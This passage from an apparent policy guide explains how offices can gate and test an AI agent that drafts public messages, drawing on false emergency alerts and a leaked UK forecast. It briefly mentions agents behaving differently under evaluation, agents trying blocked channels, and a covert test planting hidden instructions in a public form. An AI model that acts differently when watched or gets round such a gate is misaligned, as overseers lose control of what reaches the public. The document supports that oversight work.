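The office also needs enough evidence to relax the gate. By the same arithmetic as for the mailing of 4,000 letters, 300 consecutive drafts without a serious error suggest that the draft error rate is below 1%. But reviewers miss some errors, so if they catch 70%, the office needs about 430 consecutive drafts in which they find none. At 240 routine replies a day, a 1% error rate would still mean more than two faulty replies daily. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the office would need about 4,300 drafts without a detected error, or 18 working days of routine replies.

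The count should start again when the supplier changes the model, the office gives the agent new instructions, or the rules for the benefit change. The office should also decide in advance what will bring back individual review, for example one harmful error or two in a month's sample. Someone who doesn't depend on the agent's speed should make that decision. A growing queue is a reason to pause the agent or hire reviewers, but it isn't evidence that the drafts have become safer.

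### Urgent warnings

Emergency warnings are the hardest case because people can die if a warning is delayed or if an earlier false alarm has led them to ignore it. Two false alerts in the United States, one released by a person and one by software, show how each approach can fail, though neither involved an AI agent.

#### Hawaii's missile alert

On January 13, 2018, the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency sent a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile to the whole state by phone, television and radio. Wiley (2018) gave the first detailed official account, *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*, on behalf of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which oversees the networks that carry such alerts.

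A supervisor started an unannounced drill at the change of shift by playing a recording over the phone to three warning officers. The recording began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but it also included the words "this is not a drill". The day supervisor had misunderstood which shift the drill was for and was not there to oversee it. The officer at the alert terminal later wrote that they had not heard the word "exercise" and believed the attack was real. The other officers knew it was a drill. The FCC could not fully judge the officer's account because the officer refused to speak to its investigators.

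The officer chose the live alert from a menu that listed real and test messages together. The confirmation prompt read, "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" The wording was the same for tests, and the software did not show the text of the message again. The officer clicked "yes". Wiley thought the ready-made templates had made it easy to click through without concentrating on the text. The same could happen in any office that relies on templates to save time.

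| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:05 a.m. | The supervisor starts the drill |
| 8:07 | The officer sends the live alert |
| 8:08 | The officer's own phone sounds the alarm |
| 8:09 | The agency's director tells the governor that the alert is false |
| 8:12 | The agency cancels the alert, which stops further transmission but does not recall messages already delivered |
| 8:20 | The agency posts on Facebook and Twitter that there is no threat |
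| 8:26 | The agency calls the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) for advice, and nobody answers |
| 8:30 | A second call gets through |
| 8:45 | The agency sends a correction to phones, television and radio |

Hawaii's agency knew within two minutes that its missile alert was a mistake, but took another 36 to correct it through the same channels. The Department of Homeland Security inspector general's *FEMA’s Oversight of the Integrated Public Alert & Warning System (IPAWS)* (2018) found that staff knew they did not need FEMA's permission but thought it prudent to ask which type of message to use. Once FEMA answered, agreeing on one took 45 seconds. An official then had to write the correction, because the agency had a template for a missile attack but none for a false alarm.

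Requiring a second person would probably have prevented Hawaii's false missile alert. In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, testimony for the FCC to a Senate committee, McGinnis (2018) pointed out that only the sender believed the threat was real. Within weeks, Hawaii adopted a two-person rule for tests and real missile alerts, according to the Hawaii Department of Defense's *FAQs Related to the Ballistic Missile False Alert* (2018). The rule would probably have worked in this case because the other officers had heard the recording correctly. If the supervisor had left out the word "exercise", both officers might have been fooled. For a missile alert, the second person should therefore check with the military command that would have detected the launch.

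A person can't review an alert that the software doesn't show them. The inspector general also found that alert software in Pennsylvania did not let users preview a message before sending it. The city of Monterey Park, California, sent a live message when it meant to send a test, and its software could not cancel the message. FEMA had recommended preview and cancel features to suppliers since 2015 but had not required them.

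#### The earthquake in Nevada that never happened

ShakeAlert, the earthquake warning system for the US West Coast, issues alerts without human review. It detects the first waves near an earthquake and warns people farther away before the strongest shaking reaches them. *Revised Technical Implementation Plan for the ShakeAlert System* (Given, Allen and colleagues, 2018) describes how ground sensors send readings to processing centers, where two programs estimate the earthquake's location and size. Another program predicts how strongly the ground will shake in each area. A final program publishes an alert if the results meet preset thresholds.

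At 8:07 a.m. on December 4, 2025, the US Geological Survey's (USGS) ShakeAlert system published an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada. No earthquake had occurred. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) preliminarily attributes the alert to software that misinterpreted data from five sensors as an earthquake. Faulty communications had produced false readings from three of the sensors, the fourth had malfunctioned, and the fifth had picked up city noise. The system had safeguards against such signals, but they "proved insufficient in this case".

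The alert reached people hundreds of miles away, including in the San Francisco Bay Area. Five members of Congress (Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues, 2025) wrote to the USGS to ask what safeguards check anomalous readings before an alert goes out, and whether it was considering further checks.

A human check would have come too late in a real earthquake. ShakeAlert (2025) estimated that people would have had about seven seconds between the alert and strong shaking in Carson City, 12 seconds in Reno and 15 in South Lake Tahoe. A duty officer could barely read the alert in seven seconds, let alone call someone to confirm the shaking.

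Software can make some checks in that time. The same summary, which is provisional, lists no reporting station within 100 kilometers of the supposed earthquake. That would be strange for a real earthquake in an area with working sensors, and a program could check for it in a fraction of a second. However, tighter quality standards also hold back reports of real earthquakes, as USGS notes in its explanation of why some earthquakes disappear from its maps.

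ShakeAlert's record makes automatic release easier to defend. *Status and performance of the ShakeAlert® earthquake early warning system* (Lux, Smith and colleagues, 2024) covers the 95 events between October 2019 and September 2023 that the system rated strong enough for a public alert. All but one were real earthquakes, although the system badly mislocated several of them. It also missed four earthquakes above the alert threshold, all at the edge of its network. Robert de Groot, who leads ShakeAlert's operations team, told KQED that the Nevada alert was the first "through and through" false delivery. That seems to conflict with the one false event in the earlier record, unless the alert for that event reached few people or none.

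Accounts differ on how quickly the USGS corrected the alert. Mullin and colleagues wrote that the agency had quickly removed it. FOX Weather's *USGS says Nevada magnitude 5.9 earthquake didn't happen* reports that the earthquake disappeared from the agency's website within moments, but that the USGS canceled the alert only about an hour later. If so, many people may have waited longer for an explicit correction than people in Hawaii did, though they had much less reason to be afraid once no shaking came.

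#### Matching the check to the time available

The two cases can't show whether people or software make fewer mistakes, because the tasks were so different. They suggest that an agency should work out, for each type of warning, how long a check takes and how much of the warning time it would use.

Even a brief human check of an earthquake alert would use up all the warning time. Automatic release is acceptable there because the message follows a fixed form, measurements trigger it, officials set the thresholds in advance, and operators test changes before using them. Given and colleagues describe a test in which new software has to process about 120 sets of past recordings, including calibration signals that could be mistaken for earthquakes. An AI agent that reads incoming reports and writes its own evacuation order has none of these features. In an emergency, an agency's AI agent should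 only draft messages for a person, and simpler software should send any automatic alerts.

A missile or a chemical leak may leave several minutes to warn the public. Two officers can use one of those minutes to check the source and read the message, provided the wording is ready and the software separates tests from live alerts. Hurricanes leave hours or days, enough for ordinary review. For example, the Alabama emergency manager who published an inaccurate storm graphic would normally have had time to ask a forecaster.

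A two-person check around the clock requires two officers on duty for all 168 hours of the week, which takes at least nine full-time staff before allowing for holidays and illness. A small county can't pay for that, but it could arrange for the duty officer of a neighboring county or the state to give the second approval remotely. The two offices would need to practice this, because an officer who has never used the system may take too long to sign in for the warning to go out in time.

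## Testing the gate and correcting a bad release

An office with a release gate should test separately whether any message can leave without a person's release and whether reviewers stop the drafts they should. Both tests are needed because even careful reviewers can't stop text that an agent sends through an unreviewed channel, such as calendar invitations, and an agent that can't bypass the gate can still do harm if a reviewer releases everything.

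### Checking every channel

In a channel check, a tester tries to send something through every official channel using the agent's own credentials. Each system should reject the attempt. The tester doesn't ask the agent to do this, because the agent might decline even if its credentials work. The Australian Signals Directorate also warns that agents may behave differently during an evaluation.

The tester needs written permission from whoever runs each system, since the attempts look like an attack. Each message should be harmless, such as "Test 14, please ignore", and go to a test page or a colleague's address in case it gets through. For emergency alerts, the tester should use a separate copy of the system that cannot reach the public.

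| Channel | What the tester tries with the agent's credentials |
|---|---|
| Website | Publish a test page, and edit a post that is waiting for its scheduled time |
| Email | Send from the agent's account and from each shared mailbox, and switch on an automatic reply |
| Calendar | Invite an outside test address to a meeting |
| Shared documents | Open a draft folder to an outside account |
| Social media and text messages | Post, schedule and send |
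| Case-management system | Save a note in a test claimant's file, and see whether the claimant gets a message |
| Outside web forms | Submit a form on a test site that the office runs |
| Senior officials | Write to a test inbox with the same settings as the minister's |

A refusal proves little if the channel was down. After each refusal, the tester should send the same message from an account that has permission, to confirm that the channel works.

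Somebody should also try to read an unreleased draft from outside the agency. Such a test could have revealed the plug-in fault that leaked the Office for Budget Responsibility's (OBR) forecast before the UK budget in November 2025. According to NCSC's *Early access to OBR Economic and Fiscal Outlook* (2026), the plug-in was set to let visitors view PDFs in their browsers, and its documentation warned that this setting exposed each file's direct address. A tester could have uploaded a dummy file and tried to open it from a home computer. One piece of outside software, very probably automated, had already requested the forecast's expected address 520 times since the previous afternoon.

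The office should repeat the check whenever it changes the agent's tools or permissions. A software update can also open a route around the gate, which is why the NCSC says anyone relying on a website plug-in would have to test it before each publication. A monthly check would catch changes that nobody reported.

The check covers only agents the office knows about. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends keeping a register of agents, regularly comparing it with the agents that are running, and denying access to any that are not on the register. Otherwise, an agent that an employee built and connected to a shared mailbox could go untested for months.

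### Seeded errors and the airport precedent

To measure the catch rate, an office can put known mistakes, called seeded errors, into the review queue and count how many the reviewers stop. Airports have long tested baggage screeners in a similar way. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. If the security officer presses the button for a suspected threat, the system immediately shows whether the item was added by the software. The officer then looks at the bag again without the added image.

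Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analyzed 1,199,838 such projections, shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Officers who did better on the projected images also did better in the covert tests, so the projections measured a real skill. But the officers found only 79% of the smuggled items, a smaller share than they found of the projected ones. A catch rate from seeded errors may likewise overstate how many real errors reviewers catch, especially if the seeds look artificial.

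About 100 projections per officer gave scores reliable enough to compare groups. An airport would need more than 200 on average to make decisions about individuals, such as ordering retraining. The number needed also rose over the four years, because more officers scored close to the maximum and their scores no longer distinguished them. Buser and colleagues could not determine whether the officers had improved or had learned to recognize the images. They advise airports to replace the easy images when the average score approaches 90%.

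In the benefits office, someone who knows the rules could make a seed by copying a real draft and changing one thing, such as the postal deadline, the mailing list or a paragraph about appeals. The best seeds are modeled on mistakes the agent has made. Reviewers should know that the office uses seeds, but not when to expect them. They should learn whether a draft was a seed as soon as they decide on it. The original draft should go through review separately so that the claimant still gets a reply.

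A seeded error must never reach the public. The publishing service should keep a list of seeded drafts and block them even after a reviewer approves them. The office needs to test this block before it plants any errors. It should keep seeded drafts out of the live queue for emergency alerts and run drills on a separate system instead.

Spreading seeds across the day can also show when reviewers' attention drops. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research center for aviation security, describes a study of projected images in which officers with a high workload began to miss more threats after ten minutes. Officers at the airport in the larger study changed tasks about every 20 minutes. Reading letters is different work, but shorter shifts might help if reviewers miss more seeds late in the afternoon.

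Seeding cannot test every step before the queue. An airport still needs covert tests because projected images don't test bag searches or pat-downs. An office could run its own covert test by submitting a comment with hidden instructions through its public form and tracking what happens to it. *Human review*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), suggests a related exercise called "mystery shopping", in which testers supply deliberately misleading information to check whether the reviewer's input is meaningful.

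### What 150 out of 200 means

Suppose the office plants 200 seeded errors and reviewers stop 150. The measured catch rate is 75%, but another 200 seeds would probably give a slightly different result. A standard formula estimates how far chance could have moved it:

```
catch rate = 150 ÷ 200 = 0.75
margin = 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 200) = 0.06
95% interval = 0.75 ± 0.06, or 69% to 81%
```

If the office repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals it calculated this way would contain the true catch rate. The Wilson method, which the US standards institute NIST describes in its statistics handbook, is more accurate for small samples. Here it gives almost the same interval, 68.6% to 80.5%. With 15 stopped out of 20, the catch rate would still be 75%, but the Wilson interval would run from 53% to 89%, which is too wide to be very useful.

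If the office planted eight seeds a day among 400 drafts, it would need 25 working days to plant 200. Each of the seven reviewers would see about 29 seeds, far too few to rank the reviewers, so the result describes the team as a whole.

The interval accounts for chance, but not for a mix of seeds that differs from the agent's real mistakes. Suppose reviewers stopped 95 of the 100 seeds with wrong digits and 55 of the 100 that misapplied a rule, for the same total of 150. If the agent seldom gets a digit wrong but often misapplies rules, the catch rate for its real mistakes is closer to 55%. The office should therefore report the catch rate for each type separately, especially since earlier experiments found large differences between types.

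It also needs to count good drafts that reviewers refuse. A reviewer who refused everything would have a perfect catch rate.

### Why 300 clean audits still leave room for errors

Seeding drafts with errors tests how well reviewers catch them. To estimate how many mistakes reach the public, the office has to audit a random sample of released messages, with someone other than the original reviewer checking each one against its sources.

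Suppose the auditor checks 300 and finds nothing wrong. By the same arithmetic as for the mailing of 4,000 letters, a true error rate of 1% would still produce this result about 5% of the time. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, gives a shortcut called the rule of three for trials in which no patient suffered a side effect. The upper limit of the 95% interval is 3 divided by the number of cases, here 3 ÷ 300, or 1%.

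An office that sends 100,000 replies a year could therefore pass an audit with no errors found and still send up to about 1,000 faulty replies. The same guide advises asking how thorough the search for problems was. If the auditor notices only 75% of errors, the upper limit on the error rate rises to about 1.3%.

### Refusals, review times and edits

Seeds and audits take work, while the gate's software can record refusals, review times and edits automatically. These figures help to spot a change, but each has more than one possible explanation.

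A low refusal rate may mean that the drafts are good or that the reviewers are careless. The office can tell which only by measuring something else, such as the share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers catch. A sudden rise in the refusal rate may likewise be due to a bad model update or a stricter new reviewer.

Data protection law gives some offices another reason to watch this number. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) summarizes the ICO's advice that monitoring should flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its output. The law may then treat their decisions as fully automated. In the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, which examines automated recruitment, a hiring manager properly weighs up the successful candidates but rubber-stamps the rejection of those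 with low scores. An average across both groups can hide this problem, so a benefits office should look at denial letters separately from letters that grant a claim.

Managers can use review times to catch a reviewer who releases a four-page notice after eight seconds. A long review time is weaker evidence of careful reading, because the reviewer may have left the draft open while doing something else. A short time can also be legitimate, since an expert may need only a minute for a familiar letter. If managers set a minimum time, some reviewers will wait it out before clicking, and review times will no longer be useful.

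Edits can show what the agent gets wrong. If reviewers keep adding the postal deadline, the office should fix the agent's instructions. But heavy edits may only reflect a reviewer's style preferences. Edits can also make the refusal rate misleading. When a reviewer corrects a false penalty and releases the letter, the software records an approval even though the reviewer stopped a serious error. Reviewers should enter a one-word reason on the approval page, such as "fact", "recipient" or "style", for every change as well as every refusal. The ICO likewise expects organizations to log the reasons when reviewers override an AI system.

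### Correcting a bad release

Suppose the benefits office has emailed 4,000 claimants and updated its website, giving the postal deadline as April 30 when it is April 24. At 11 a.m. a housing adviser phones to point out the mistake. The office should take these steps in order, though with enough staff it can begin several at once.

1. Stop the agent. Any reviewer should be able to do this without asking a manager, using a switch outside the agent. The same person pauses the publishing service, because approved messages with the same mistake may be waiting to go out. Nobody should wipe the agent's files or restart it yet, since they may show where the date came from.

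2. Withdraw or replace the message. The web page needs the right date immediately, because an empty page would leave claimants with no deadline at all. Staff then have to clear stored copies. When the OBR's developer renamed the leaked forecast at 12:07 p.m., a separate company's servers, which kept copies to speed up the website, continued to deliver it until 4:16 p.m. The OBR had tried to clear the copies through its web host, but this did not immediately work across the whole network. An agency should find out in advance who can clear them.

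3. Notify the recipients. The correction should go to the same 4,000 people by the same channel, with the right date in the subject line. It could read: "The deadline for renewing by post is April 24. Our email this morning gave the wrong date. If you have already posted your form, you do not need to do anything." A person should write it and a second person should check it, because another mistake would leave claimants unsure which email to believe. After its false missile alert, Hawaii's emergency agency prepared a correction template, according to NPSTC's *FCC, Hawaii Issue Reports on False Alert*.

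4. Preserve the log. The office copies the drafts, approvals and sources before any system deletes them, including logs that suppliers hold. The first investigation into the OBR leak counted 43 downloads. With fuller logs from the web host, the NCSC counted at least 24,701. It could not check any release before March 2025, because those logs no longer existed.

5. Find other messages with the same fault. Staff search for the wrong date in letters, automatic replies, translations, briefings and drafts still in the queue. They should also look at everything the agent wrote from the same source or under the same instructions. In the OBR's case, the NCSC found that the forecast published in March 2025 had been open to early readers too, with 16 successful requests before the chancellor finished speaking.

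6. Publish a correction. Many people will have seen the wrong date without receiving the email. The office puts a dated note on the web page and leaves it there at least until the deadline has passed. It also tells the journalists and advice charities that are likely to have copied the notice. An official with the legal power to do so must decide whether to accept forms posted between April 24 and April 30, and the note should state the answer.

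The office should rehearse correcting a bad release, using a harmless message. The Government of Canada suggests measuring the time to pause an agent, the time to fix the problem and the number of cases affected.

### What nobody can recall

The first email stays in 4,000 inboxes, and some claimants will read only that one. If the deadline is close, the office may need to phone or text those who could lose money, starting with people who have not yet renewed.

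Copies spread faster than most offices can react. Reuters published figures from the OBR's forecast six minutes after the first download. The OBR took another 26 minutes to remove the file, and by the end of the chancellor's speech, people and automated services had downloaded the full document 22,347 times. Messaging apps and social networks had fetched it to make previews, and a copy had appeared on the Internet Archive.

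Withdrawing a market-sensitive document can't reverse trades already made on it, and may prolong the unfairness because those who already have the document keep their advantage. An agency that publishes such documents should decide beforehand when it would instead release the whole document to everyone.

False alarms also damage trust in later alerts, and a correction cannot fully restore it. The FCC warned that Hawaii's false alert had harmed the credibility of alert messages, which could be dangerous in a real emergency.

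### Records of drafts and approvals

US federal agencies must keep some of the material that a release gate produces. Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026) reports on the National Archives' August 21 memo, *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*. Under the memo, what an agency must keep depends on how it uses the material, for example whether staff circulate it, rely on it in a decision or save it in an agency system for official business.

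A draft that reaches the reviewer's queue is probably a record, because the agent's output has entered an agency system and an official acts on it. The approval is probably a record too, because it is the agency's evidence that somebody authorized the notice. A rough answer that an employee reads and never uses probably isn't one. A general log of everything employees do with AI doesn't become a record merely because the agency keeps it, but it does if, for instance, investigators extract part of it to examine a bad release.

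An agency may destroy records only under a schedule that the National Archives has approved. The final notice follows the schedule for its type of record, such as email, whether or not AI wrote it. Agencies can often destroy drafts much sooner. The National Archives allows them to destroy an "intermediary" record, one used to create a later record, as soon as the later record exists. An agency that did this with every draft could not investigate a mistake discovered six months later. An agency would be wise to keep the approved version, the refused versions and the reasons at least until the deadlines for appeals and complaints have passed.

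The memo covers only the Federal Records Act, so privacy law and court orders to preserve evidence apply separately. A state or city office has to follow its own records law. Some agencies have broader internal rules. Guidance from the U.S. Army (2025), for example, makes system owners responsible for capturing and managing records generated through AI, and covers all user interactions, including prompts.

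Errors planted to test the gate need clear labels in the archive. Without labels, a journalist who obtains the file years later could mistake a planted deadline for a real one.

### Widening or withdrawing an agent's permissions

As an office comes to trust its agent more, it may want to let the agent read claimants' files or draft a new kind of letter. The office should set the criteria for granting such permissions before anyone requests one, and add them one at a time so that it can tell which change caused a problem. The thresholds below are examples.

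| Evidence | Enough to widen | Enough to withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Channel check | Every system refused, and nothing has changed since | One message got out |
| Catch rate on seeded errors | The whole 95% interval is above 70% | The whole interval is below 70% |
| Audit of released messages | No serious errors in 300 | A serious error that traces back to the permission |
| The agent's conduct | No attempts to go beyond its task | An attempt to use a blocked channel, even if it failed |
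| Correction drill | Staff stopped the agent and sent a test correction within 30 minutes | Staff could not stop the agent |
| Responsibility | A named owner, and enough reviewers for the extra drafts | No owner |

With 150 of 200 seeds stopped, the interval starts at 69%, so the office could neither widen nor withdraw on that evidence and would need more seeds. If reviewers went on to stop 300 of 400, the interval would narrow to about 71% to 79%, and the result would pass.

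An office should withdraw an agent's permissions much faster than it widens them. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that systems automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. A person can restore them after finding the cause, so the office would lose a few hours of drafting if the alarm was false. A low catch rate needs a different response because the reviewers may have too much work, and the office might only need to cut the number of drafts.

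None of this evidence justifies giving the agent a credential to publish. If the office exempts a type of message from individual release, the publishing service can send it from an approved template.

The office can withdraw an agent's permissions only if staff can still do the agent's work. The ICO suggests having a fallback and agreeing how long to use it while developers fix the system. The Government of Canada advises having experts occasionally do the agent's tasks by hand and comparing the results, which can show that either the agent or the staff need retraining. In the benefits office, officials could write one day's notices each month without the agent.
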